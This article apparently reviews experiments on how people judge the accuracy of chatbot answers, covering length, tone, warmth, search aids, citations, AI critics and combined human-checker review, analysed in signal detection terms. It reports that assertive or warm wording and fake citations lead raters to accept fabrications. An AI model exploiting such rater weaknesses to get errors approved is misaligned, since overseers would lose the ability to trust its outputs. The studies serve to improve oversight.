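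In a second experiment, 179 of the participants read responses of three lengths, each saying that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest responses, with a median of nine words, gave only the answer and the level of certainty. Participants were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. The data were 25 times as likely if long and short explanations affected confidence differently as if they did not.

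However, the extra text did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. The average area under the curve was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers without explanations, and the data favoured no difference by about four to one. In signal detection terms, length shifted response bias toward acceptance but changed sensitivity little. Both areas were lower than with ordinary explanations, probably because the researchers assigned the "sure" and "not sure" wording without regard to whether the answer was right.

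The long and short explanations sometimes differed in content as well as length. For a question about what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, the long "not sure" explanation raises a doubt about the model's answer but concludes that it is most likely right, while the short one ends by naming a different option as correct. Readers therefore had good reason to be more confident after the long version. This may have contributed to the gap in confidence between long and short explanations, but it can't explain why short explanations raised confidence compared with none.

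The "matched wording" rows in the table come from a further analysis of only the cases where the stated certainty happened to fit the model's own confidence. People's judgments were clearly better in these cases. The improvement is probably somewhat overstated, because Steyvers and colleagues chose the cut-offs between "sure", "somewhat sure" and "not sure" to give good results on the same data. However, they report that other cut-offs did not change the results much.

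The participants had little relevant knowledge of their own. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the model's answers. Experts might rely less on length, but this study can't show whether they do.

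Detail can also influence which of two answers people trust more. When Łajewska and Balog (2026) asked people to make this choice in *Trust Me on This*, many picked the answer of objectively lower quality when it was clearer, more detailed or more actionable.

### Length and error detection in one experiment

While Steyvers and colleagues measured confidence, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 professionals to judge whether ChatGPT outputs for 15 reasoning problems were correct. Each output contained an analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion. Eight were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had changed the conclusion and left the reasoning intact. They grouped the outputs by length into short, medium and long.

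| Output length | Wrong outputs rejected (95% interval) | Correct outputs accepted (95% interval) | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 72% (53–85%) | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 81% (72–88%) | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 80% (54–93%) | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Friedman and colleagues suggest that errors may be easiest to spot in outputs of medium length. Participants were best at telling wrong answers from correct ones in medium outputs, while in short outputs they rejected wrong answers no more often than correct ones. At every length, they leaned toward accepting answers.

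The evidence that detection peaks at medium length is weak, because the intervals are wide. If the two rates in each row had independent errors, the 95% interval for d' would run from about 0.4 to 1.5 for medium outputs and from −0.5 to 1.1 for long ones, so the true values could easily be equal. The uncertainty is probably greater than this, since the statistical model allowed for differences between questions but not between participants.

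Each problem also had only one output, so length did not vary within a problem. The seven wrong outputs were spread over three lengths, with only two or three per length on average, so one unusually obvious error among the medium outputs could produce the whole pattern.

The experiment also provides little evidence about fabricated details in long answers. Its outputs ranged from 42 to 150 words, so even the "long" ones were shorter than many chatbot answers. The errors were in reasoning, so a reader could find them without outside knowledge, and they were always in the conclusion. Some participants noticed that the analysis seemed sound "but then there is a switch at the end". A rater looking for an invented date in a biography doesn't know where to look, and in the derivation above, an answer with many claims is harder to check because the rater has to search through them.

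### Rating claim by claim

Asking raters to judge each claim separately could reduce several of these problems. Raters have to consider every claim, and the length of the answer should influence them less. False alarms also matter less if an answer's score is the share of its claims that the rater accepts, because wrongly flagging one of 30 claims lowers the score by about 3 percentage points instead of leading the rater to reject the whole answer. The rater in the derivation could then return to a false-alarm rate of 20% per claim and, given enough time, catch 75% of fabrications at any length, though they would wrongly flag about six claims in an answer of 30. This advantage disappears if one flagged claim is enough to reject the answer.

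Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) found in *LongEval* that researchers rarely had raters judge long summaries part by part. Of 162 papers on long summaries, 118 reported no human evaluation of the summaries, and 37 of the other 44 had raters judge each summary as a whole. Krishna and colleagues compared the two methods on 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles, with three annotators per summary. On a 100-point scale, the annotators' scores for the same summary had an average standard deviation of 14.0 when they rated it as a whole and 7.8 when they rated each clause. For the stories alone, the figures were 18.5 and 6.8.

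This is a large gain in consistency, but it doesn't show that raters found more fabrications. An average of many small judgments varies less than one overall impression, even if the judgments are inaccurate. If annotators flagged clauses at random in a 20-clause summary, with a 10% chance of flagging each one, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 6.7, close to the figure for the stories.

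*CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent comparison that used the same raters for both methods. Six physicians rated answers to patients' questions, some written by doctors and some by models. Three physicians rated each answer both as a whole and sentence by sentence, with up to six sentences per answer. Their agreement on correctness was 0.74 for whole answers and 0.88 to 0.90 for sentences, where 1 is perfect. Their agreement on relevance was 0.71 for whole answers but only about 0.3 for sentences, presumably because a sentence may be relevant only as part of the whole answer.

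High agreement on correctness may again reflect a readiness to accept. Bologna and colleagues measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which does not adjust for how often raters use each label, so two physicians who each accepted a random 97% of sentences would score about 0.91 with three labels. Bologna and colleagues also suggest that rating by sentence may counteract biases related to length, but they had no answer key and could not test whether the physicians caught more errors.

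Rating sentence by sentence took nearly twice as long, at 460 seconds per answer instead of 239. Rating only a sample of the sentences can save much of that time. Ratings based on three sentences correlated above 0.8 with ratings based on six, and Krishna and colleagues got similar rankings of summaries from half the clauses. A sample is enough to estimate how reliable a model is overall, but a rater who checks half the claims in an answer will miss any fabrication in the other half.

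In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built an interface for comparing two answers. It splits both answers into claims, fades the less relevant ones and links similar claims across the two. They asked 160 crowdworkers which answer was more helpful and compared the choices with those recorded in an existing dataset of human preferences. Agreement with the dataset rose from 61.6% with ordinary text to 66.3% with claims, and each comparison took 18 seconds longer. By the √2 formula, d' rose from about 0.4 to 0.6. This d' is for helpfulness, however, and the preferred answer in the dataset can contain an invented detail. They also excluded pairs whose lengths differed by more than 30 words, so the study can't show whether splitting answers into claims reduces a preference for longer answers.

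The best evidence on whether experts can detect errors when they judge one claim at a time comes from *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026). PhD-level specialists checked claims from long research reports that models had written on questions the specialists had proposed in their own fields. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and four in five of these were unsupported. The specialists knew that their full pay depended on passing such tests, but they judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly, while calling every claim unsupported would have scored 80%.

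That accuracy is consistent with very different levels of sensitivity (d'). If the specialists never flagged a supported claim, they caught 51% of the unsupported ones, and their sensitivity was high despite a strong bias toward accepting claims. If they flagged 68% of both kinds, their accuracy would be the same but their d' would be 0. Either way, they made many errors even though the researchers had already picked out the claims for them, so each part of a long answer is still difficult to check after the answer is split up.

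Showing readers the separate claims without asking them to judge each one may help even less. In *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), 26 researchers used an interface that matched each claim in a model's answer to evidence in scientific papers and marked the unsupported ones. The researchers trusted the model less than they did with ordinary citations, but they relied on its text just as much when editing it.

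## Why raters lean toward accepting what they read

Most of the raters described so far leaned toward accepting, but a positive c doesn't explain why. The tone of an answer might reassure them. They might also expect models to be right, rarely see errors, or be tired. Any of these could make errors harder to notice as well, which would lower d'.

### Factual errors in assertive answers

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers check 900 texts, most written by models, for ten kinds of error. Other crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Because different people did the two jobs, the scores can't show whether the quality raters missed the factual errors or noticed them and didn't mind.

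Raters' general impression of an answer also affected how many errors they marked. Hosking and colleagues included some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant but should have been no less factual, yet crowdworkers marked more factual errors in them. The bad impression seems to have shifted the raters' criterion, making them more willing to flag errors even though the facts had not changed. A good impression may make them less willing.

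In a second experiment, hidden instructions made models write cautiously or assertively. The researchers checked some of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rate.

| Tone of the answers | Crowdworkers marked a factual error | Researchers marked a factual error | Highest possible hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

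The last column assumes that every flag by a crowdworker was correct and that the researchers checked a typical sample. On those assumptions, crowdworkers missed at least nine in ten factual errors in assertive answers. They were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they probably had little time to do so. They earned 60 pence per pair of answers and a median of more than £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent under three minutes on each pair.

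We can't tell from these totals whether assertiveness changed the crowdworkers' criterion or their sensitivity. Suppose d' was 1 for both cautious and assertive answers, but crowdworkers needed more evidence to flag an assertive one. Hit rates of 25% and 7%, respectively, with false-alarm rates of 4.6% and 0.7%, would produce the observed totals. A constant false-alarm rate of 1% with hit rates of 50% and 6% would produce them too, but d' would then have fallen from 2.3 to 0.8. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing how many of the crowdworkers' flags matched the researchers' own. The researchers checked only about 60 answers for each set of instructions, so the apparent doubling of true errors from cautious to assertive answers could be due to chance.

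### Conversational, warm and polite chatbots

Later experiments varied other aspects of tone. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people try an AI assistant that gave them misinformation in a more or less conversational style. One of its false claims was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). People trusted the conversational version more, which Liao and Sundar attribute to a weakening of negative assumptions about machines, such as the belief that they can't make subjective judgments. But because the chatbot never gave accurate information, the experiment can't show whether participants became more trusting of everything or less able to tell true claims from false ones.

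In a 2026 Radboud University study, people who had passed a quiz on the subject judged a fluent chatbot with errors about as credible as a curt, accurate one. They may have missed the errors despite their knowledge, or noticed some and still given the chatbot credit for its fluency. This comparison can't show which, because the chatbots differed in both style and accuracy.

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) varied a chatbot's tone and accuracy independently. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with the chatbot, which got three of them right. For the warm version, a model rewrote the neutral answers with emojis and emotional words but kept the facts the same, and each answer began with "Amazing question!"

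Warmth roughly doubled the odds that participants would agree with a wrong answer (p = 0.030) and nearly doubled the odds for a right one (p = 0.057). For example, someone who accepted 50% of wrong answers and 80% of right ones from the neutral chatbot would accept about 67% and 89% from the warm one. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d') would stay near 0.8, while their bias toward accepting answers (c) would rise from 0.4 to 0.8.

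Yazan and colleagues emphasise the effect on wrong answers, the only one of the two effects that was statistically significant. But the two estimates are almost the same size, which fits a shifted criterion better than a loss of sensitivity. Both estimates are imprecise, and the effect across all answers was not significant (p = 0.077), so a moderate change in sensitivity remains possible.

People who trusted chatbots more in general also agreed more with both right and wrong answers, as did people who were more familiar with the topic. Surprisingly, familiarity did not help people reject wrong answers, but participants rated their own familiarity and may have overestimated it. They were also about as likely to visit an outside website when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right, so wrong answers evidently did not arouse enough suspicion to prompt more checking.

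Politeness had the opposite effect in the student quiz by Pak and colleagues. With the polite chatbot, students were more cautious and slightly better at telling correct answers from false ones. They also found the quiz more mentally demanding, which suggests that they read the answers more carefully. But the polite wording may have made some fabrications easier to spot. One false answer credited Hearst Castle to an invented architect, Giancarlo Fabbroni, and its polite version ended by saying that his role "warrants polite further inquiry". The polite version of the correct answer did not suggest further inquiry. The style was also formal, with phrases such as "with respect", so it differed from the warmth that Yazan and colleagues tested.

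### Deferring to wrong advice

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on what people do when they can decline to answer. The 3,132 participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Some could consult a chatbot, which was almost always wrong.

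In the first experiment, people without the chatbot declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In a later experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, the share fell from 35% to 1%. Across the experiments, when accuracy earned no money, people without the chatbot answered 27.5% of questions correctly, and people with it only 9.2%. The advice therefore replaced answers people would have got right, as well as filling gaps in their knowledge.

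Financial incentives helped somewhat. In one experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with a reminder on every question. Among them, those with the chatbot declined to answer 8% of questions and got 16% right, while those without it declined 41% and got 27% right. At these rates, the average participant would lose about 36 cents over six questions with the chatbot and 3 cents without it.

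Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond, but their confidence data are also compatible with an unchanged threshold. When a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, answering is worthwhile if the chance of being right is above 50%. In the experiment that measured confidence, paid participants with the chatbot had an average confidence of 73.5 out of 100, so answering was worthwhile by their own estimate. Without the chatbot, average confidence was only 37.7, but people still answered 79% of the questions. Their average confidence in those answers was at most about 48, even assuming they had no confidence in the answers they withheld. The chatbot's advice may therefore have made people too confident without changing how much confidence they needed to answer.

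The experiments also can't separate sensitivity from bias, because the chatbot gave almost no correct advice that participants could have wrongly rejected. They do show that some participants had knowledge they didn't use. When advice appeared automatically, payment doubled the share of correct answers from 7% to 14%, but it made no difference to people without advice, who got 27% right either way. Payment may have led people to compare the advice with their own knowledge, or just made them less willing to follow it.

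The pattern also appears when an AI is sometimes right. Marcoccia and colleagues describe experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026), who secretly varied the AI's accuracy. Participants who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and neither payment nor time pressure eliminated the effect.

### Truth bias and rare errors

People also lean toward believing each other, a tendency psychologists call *truth bias*. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of more than 200 studies of lie detection. On average, people correctly judged 61% of truthful statements and 47% of lies. With lies as the signal, d' is only 0.20 and c is 0.18. A common explanation is that most everyday statements are honest, so people believe what they hear unless something makes them suspicious.

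In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, the strength of the lean depends on how "unsure" responses are counted. For minor hallucinations, c is about 1.0 if "unsure" counts as acceptance, much higher than the value for lies. If "unsure" counts as a flag, c is about 0.3, not far from the value for lies. The comparison is rough either way, because people judging lies often watch or listen to a speaker who may have a motive to deceive, while people reading a chatbot's answer have only the text.

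Truth bias differs from the *prevalence effect*, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. False alarms usually fall as well in such experiments, which suggests that people need more evidence before they report a target when targets are rare. Truth bias appears even when half the statements are lies.

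Wrong answers were common in the chatbot experiments, so rarity can't explain why people accepted so much. The share of wrong answers was 30% in Pak and colleagues' quiz, half in Yazan and colleagues' study, two thirds in Nahar and colleagues', and nearly all in Marcoccia and colleagues'. Participants probably expected chatbots to be right more often than these were. Without feedback, someone could read six wrong answers in a row and never learn that this expectation was mistaken.

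None of these experiments tested the prevalence effect directly. Researchers could test it by giving raters the same fabrications in two sets, one with 50% fabricated answers and one with 2%. If hits and false alarms both fell in the second set, raters would have raised their criterion for calling an answer fabricated. If only hits fell, they would probably have read less closely.

In peer review, for example, fabrications are rare but some get through. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI-written text, reported about 100 fabricated citations in roughly 50 of the more than 4,800 papers at the NeurIPS 2025 conference. If each paper had 40 references, about one reference in 2,000 was fabricated. A reviewer could check hundreds without finding one, and many reviewers probably don't check references at all. The count is a poor measure of how many fabrications reviewers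 catch, because it leaves out the papers they rejected.

### Fatigue

In one study of text, tired raters accepted less, although factory inspectors often accept more late in a shift. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, had people judge whether pieces of news were legitimate or fake. Accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 judgments and declined after about 30, when participants increasingly answered "fake". This drift toward "fake" is a change in criterion, which could lower accuracy even if sensitivity stayed the same.

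The evidence is thin, however. The median participant judged only 12 items, so the decline depends on the minority who kept going. The reported totals are also inconsistent, since 2,318 judgments by 1,054 people average about two each, but the stated minimum is five. Judging whether a news item is fake is a different task from finding one invented detail in an otherwise accurate answer.

In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) report that raters became more accepting over three rounds of evaluating several models. The raters relied more and more on surface features and judged wrong but well-written answers credible. But the tasks became denser and the rating forms changed from round to round, so tiredness may have had little to do with the change.

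Fatigue could make raters more likely to accept what they read or more likely to reject it. A tired rater may default to the verdict the task has led them to expect, which would usually be "fine" in factory inspection and could be "fake" in a study about fake news. Researchers could test this by randomising the order of items, varying the share of fabricated items between sessions, and comparing hits and false alarms early and late in each session.

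### When accepting by default is reasonable

Leaning toward acceptance can be reasonable. Under the formula for the best criterion, raters should need strong evidence before flagging a detail if fabrications are rare and both kinds of error are equally harmful. At the hallucination rate that O'Kane and colleagues cite for AI-written clinical notes, even a perfect rater would have to check about 68 sentences to find one hallucination, which would take nearly seven hours at six minutes per sentence. It makes more sense to accept most sentences and check those where an error would do serious harm.

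Suspicion can also lead raters to reject correct answers. In Yazan and colleagues' study, people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were much more likely to reject its answer, whether it was right or wrong.

Following the chatbot's advice may have been reasonable even on the film questions. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people who did so were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was almost always wrong. But participants had no obvious way of knowing this, and some newer models often answered most of the same questions correctly. However, Marcoccia and colleagues also point out that people usually move only about a third of the way toward another person's advice, so their participants deferred to the chatbot far more than people normally defer to each other.

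The argument is much weaker as a defence of trusting an answer because it sounds assertive. Whether it is sensible to accept claims by default depends on how common errors are and how much harm they do, so an assertive tone should matter only if assertive answers are more often right. Hosking and colleagues found no sign that they were. A person's confidence can be informative if they know the limits of their knowledge, but these models sounded confident because of a one-line instruction. Magnus argues more generally in *On trusting chatbots* that chatbots pose a new problem for the strategies people use to decide which sources to believe.

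In experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory with a model that argued either for it or against it. Both versions changed beliefs substantially. The truth had no consistent advantage, although arguments against the theories produced more of the large changes in belief. The models were allowed to lie, so this is a harder test than an ordinary answer with an accidental fabrication. People may still be good at judging the arguments themselves, as the paper also cites evidence that they are not gullible and respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones.

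Accepting a claim without checking it may be reasonable for a rater but bad for the developer who uses the ratings. A rater paid a fixed amount per pair of answers loses time by looking up a claim and usually loses nothing by missing a fabrication, but the approved fabrication becomes part of the developer's training data.

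## What searching, sources and AI assistance add

To reduce the number of fabrications raters approve, a developer can give them a search box, a list of sources or a second model's opinion. These aids can raise d' by adding evidence, such as a web page with the true date. They can also make raters more suspicious or more trusting without providing evidence about the particular claim, which mainly shifts the criterion. A notice that AI makes mistakes, for example, applies equally to true and false claims, although the warning in the earlier experiment may have raised d' a little by making people read more closely. Separating the two effects requires testing raters on supported claims as well as fabricated ones.

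### Searching for the answer

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, had 560 adults in the United States each rate the accuracy of nine answers on a scale from 1 to 5. Three answers were genuine, three contained minor hallucinations and three contained major ones. Models had again written the false versions on request. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw the top three Google results for each question, which the researchers had chosen in advance. People in the third group had to run a search themselves, starting from a suggested query that they could change.

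| Search results | Genuine | Minor hallucination | Major hallucination | Gap, genuine to minor | Gap, genuine to major |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 | 0.32 | 0.97 |
| Fixed | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 | 0.62 | 1.34 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 | 0.74 | 1.53 |

Both aids lowered the ratings of altered answers. The fixed results left ratings of genuine answers unchanged, so they did more than make people suspicious. Searching for oneself raised the ratings of genuine answers, so sensitivity must have increased. Dividing the gap between the ratings of genuine and minor answers by the spread of the ratings gives about 0.5 without search results, 0.8 with fixed ones and 1.0 with one's own search. These figures resemble d' but are higher than d' would be for single answers, because each participant's rating is an average over three.

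Fixed results also seem to have made people slightly more suspicious. The midpoint between the average ratings for genuine and minor answers fell from 3.82 to 3.68 with fixed results, but only to 3.79 in the group that searched. About 91% of the results contained a correct answer in both groups, so their quality doesn't explain the difference. Nahar and colleagues suspect that people discount evidence when a system offers it in support of its own answer. The difference between the two search groups on genuine answers was barely significant (p = 0.045), so this explanation needs support from a replication.

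The questions were about popular misconceptions, which many web pages correct, but a search for an obscure date in a biography might find nothing. Even after searching, people rated minor hallucinations 3.42 on average, still on the "accurate" side of the scale.

### Links, labels and verification buttons

Seeing a source may make people trust an answer more even if they don't check it. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed AI-written search answers to a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Reference links raised trust in the answers, and invalid or hallucinated links raised it as much as valid ones. Coloured highlighting of the model's confidence lowered trust whether the confidence was high or low, so neither feature helped people judge which answers to trust.

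Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, found that even random citations increased trust. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less. They may have found that some citations were irrelevant, or may have checked because they already had doubts.

The experiment by Liao and Sundar, in which a health assistant gave misinformation in a more or a less conversational tone, also tested a verification tool. One group saw an icon warning that the information might be wrong. A second had to click a button that checked whether evidence backed the answer, a third could choose whether to click it, and a fourth had no tool. The icon alone made no difference. Trust fell only among people who clicked, and nearly half of those given the choice did, according to McVerry. People who choose to click may be more sceptical to begin with, but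 requiring the click avoids this problem.

The tool's effect on sensitivity is unknown because every answer was misinformation. Its benefit also depends on how many people use it. If half of the people in the search experiment had searched and the rest had rated as the unaided group did, the average gap between genuine and minor answers would have been 0.53 instead of 0.74.

In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026) found that cues to verify information did not make people more likely to do so. People were more likely to verify information when they doubted it, and less likely when it came with highly credible sources. A fabricated citation to a respected journal could therefore make people less likely to check it.

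### Research that strengthens belief in a wrong answer

Looking things up helped with popular misconceptions, but it may help less when raters can't easily interpret what they find. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to judge answers to 48 questions over several weeks. Each question had two possible answers, and the topics were contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, a constructed language. GPT-4 had answered 75% of the questions correctly, but participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

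For each question, participants first estimated the probability of each answer. They then saw GPT-4's answer and argument and revised their estimates. After about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools, they gave their final estimates. Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help check that answer.

Participants with this guidance were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither group did better than someone would have by accepting every answer from GPT-4. The guidance may have slightly reduced accuracy, since the first 67 participants did worse with it (72% against 74%), but the remaining 39 did not. Subject experts later reviewed the guidance for the 12 questions GPT-4 had got wrong and thought only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a layperson toward the right answer.

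Participants could have detected some of GPT-4's errors and still only matched its accuracy. When 75% of answers are right, wrongly rejecting 1% of the right ones lowers accuracy as much as rejecting 3% of the wrong ones raises it. Participants who rejected 10% of right answers and 26% of wrong ones would score 74%, with a d' of about 0.6. Participants' estimates moved further toward GPT-4's answer when it was right than when it was wrong, which is direct evidence that they had some sensitivity to errors.

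But participants also became more confident in GPT-4's answer after the research when the answer was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. A fruitless search is some evidence in an answer's favour. If a search exposes 30% of wrong answers and never contradicts a right one, a reader who starts out 75% sure and finds no contradiction should end up 81% sure. But average confidence across all the wrong answers, including the exposed ones, should fall to 57%. An average rise suggests that participants treated a fruitless search as stronger confirmation than it was, although some rise would be reasonable if they had started out trusting GPT-4 too little. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs.

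In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered four such questions each after chatting freely with a model. The model alone was right 75% of the time, while people with its help were right only 69% of the time. Others first read the model's arguments for both answers and scored 73%, not significantly different from the model's score. In *Confirmation bias*, an extended version of the paper, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) also report that the two-sided arguments improved accuracy on questions where the model was wrong.

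An earlier study, by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, was more encouraging: people working with a model did better than either the model or people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that on factual questions, people who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model (4.5 on average, against 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly). They suggest that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise deferred to the model, which would improve their results even if they couldn't spot its errors. The difference in conversation length fits this explanation, but harder questions would also lead to longer conversations and more mistakes.

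The researchers tested simple aids on two-choice questions with lay judges. They say their results provide little evidence about stronger methods, such as debates over several turns, or about expert judges.

### Critiques written by models

A model can point to the error itself rather than suggest where to look. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested this early on in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They asked people to list the flaws in summaries of long passages. Some participants saw eight critiques from a model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. In summaries that other people had written to mislead, participants found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them.

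With help, people raised more objections, but the share that were valid hardly changed, at 71% with help and 73% without. They made 0.96 valid objections per misleading summary instead of 0.62, which implies about 0.39 invalid ones instead of 0.23. They also criticised 78% of the model-written summaries, up from 54%. These summaries had no answer key, so the increase mixes better detection with a greater readiness to object. Most of the additional criticisms concerned minor flaws or missing content, and objections to accuracy rose only modestly.

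In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to criticise computer code. It caught far more planted bugs than experienced contractors, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. But it also reported more bugs that did not exist, so a tool meant to catch fabrications can introduce new ones. Longer critiques caught more real bugs and contained more false ones, much as if a rater had lowered the criterion for reporting a bug. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT could delete its false reports. Their critiques were more comprehensive than the model's alone for the same number of false or trivial complaints, so the combination improved sensitivity as well as moving the criterion.

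They also applied CriticGPT to answers from ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called flawless, most of them unrelated to code. Where it reported a problem, a second person who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. Part of this difference probably arises because CriticGPT had picked out the more doubtful answers. A persuasive critique might also turn a rater against a good answer.

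### Showing evidence or showing a verdict

The most informative recent experiments come from Google DeepMind. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. Specialist raters labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. An AI checker based on Gemini 1.5 Pro split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual crowdworkers who could search the web but had no AI help.

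Jain and colleagues then gave different groups different parts of the checker's output. They report results for 280 sentences on which the checker was unsure and its verdicts were right only 60.5% of the time.

| What raters saw | Correct overall | Correct when the checker was right | Correct when the checker was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
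| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row.) Reasoning and verdicts pulled raters toward the checker's conclusion whether or not it was sound, a pattern called over-reliance. Quotations alone helped when the checker was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong, presumably because raters could still draw a different conclusion from them. The published results don't separate accurate sentences from inaccurate ones, so d' can't be calculated. Still, the overall gain, with no measurable loss whether the checker was right or wrong, suggests that the quotations added usable evidence.

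Showing raters arguments for both "accurate" and "inaccurate" avoided over-reliance but did not improve accuracy (64.9%). This version had about twice as much text as any other, and many raters may have skipped the text. Offering raters a bonus of an hour's pay for reaching 80% accuracy did not reduce over-reliance on verdicts.

In a later round, when the raters had more practice, they judged 74.1% of the difficult sentences correctly without help, and quotations no longer made a significant difference. Experienced raters may find the same evidence without the quotations. The checker's full output, including its stated confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0%.

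### When a person and a checker beat the better of the two

Developers can also collect human and automated judgments separately and then combine them. Whether this helps depends on how much their errors overlap. Suppose an automated checker flags 80 of 100 fabricated claims and a person flags 60. If their errors are independent, the person will catch about 12 of the 20 fabrications that the checker misses. If the person catches only fabrications that the checker also catches, combining their judgments will catch no more than the checker does alone.

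| | Fabrications flagged | Supported claims flagged | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker alone | 80 | 5 | 2.49 |
| Person alone | 60 | 10 | 1.53 |
| Flag if either does, independent errors | 92 | 14.5 | 2.46 |
| Flag if either does, shared errors | 80 | 10 | 2.12 |
| Weigh both sets of evidence, independent errors | 90 | 5 | 2.92 |

Flagging whatever either of them flags catches 12 more fabrications even though d' stays about the same, because false alarms nearly triple. This rule mostly lowers the criterion. A real gain requires weighing how strongly each of them doubts a claim. If r is the correlation between the person's evidence and the checker's among claims of the same kind, the best weighting gives

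d'² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2r·d₁·d₂) ÷ (1 − r²).

The combined d' is 2.92 when the person's and the checker's errors are uncorrelated (r = 0) and 2.62 when r is 0.3. The person adds nothing when r reaches 0.62, the ratio of the person's d' to the checker's. A person who reads the checker's verdict before judging will tend to make the same errors, so collecting the two judgments separately protects the gain from combining them.

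People often review a checker's verdicts and overrule those that seem wrong. *EduPanel* (2026) measured how well experts do this when an AI judge rates teaching videos. The experts disagreed with 44% of the AI ratings that had planted errors and 10% of the correct ones, which gives a d' of 1.13 and a c of 0.72. They caught 55% of the largest errors and 29% of the smallest.

With those rates, reviewing would lower the DeepMind checker's accuracy from 87.7% to about 84%. The checker is wrong on 12.3% of sentences, and reviewers would correct its errors on 5.4% of all sentences but overturn correct verdicts on 8.8%. On the 280 sentences where the checker is right only 60.5% of the time, the same reviewers would raise accuracy to about 72%. Reviewing every sentence helps only if the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate exceeds the ratio of right verdicts to wrong ones. This may be why Vaccaro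 and colleagues, whose review of 106 experiments is summarised by Recchia and colleagues, found that people and AI together usually did worse than AI alone when the AI was better than the people.

Jain and colleagues used people only where the checker was unsure. They ran it up to 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that agreed. For the 280 sentences with a confidence of 62% or less, they replaced its verdict with the majority vote of several unaided raters, who were right 71.3% of the time. This raised accuracy on the full set from 87.7% to 89.3%, while using majority votes for every sentence would have given only 80.6%. Unaided raters also did worse on the sentences the checker got wrong, but this overlap was too small to remove the gain.

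The combination reached 91.3% when raters saw search results and quotations. Some of this further gain may come from practice rather than the quotations, because many of these raters had already done the task. In the later round, practised raters without AI help brought the combination to 90.3%. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so the gains may be slightly overstated.

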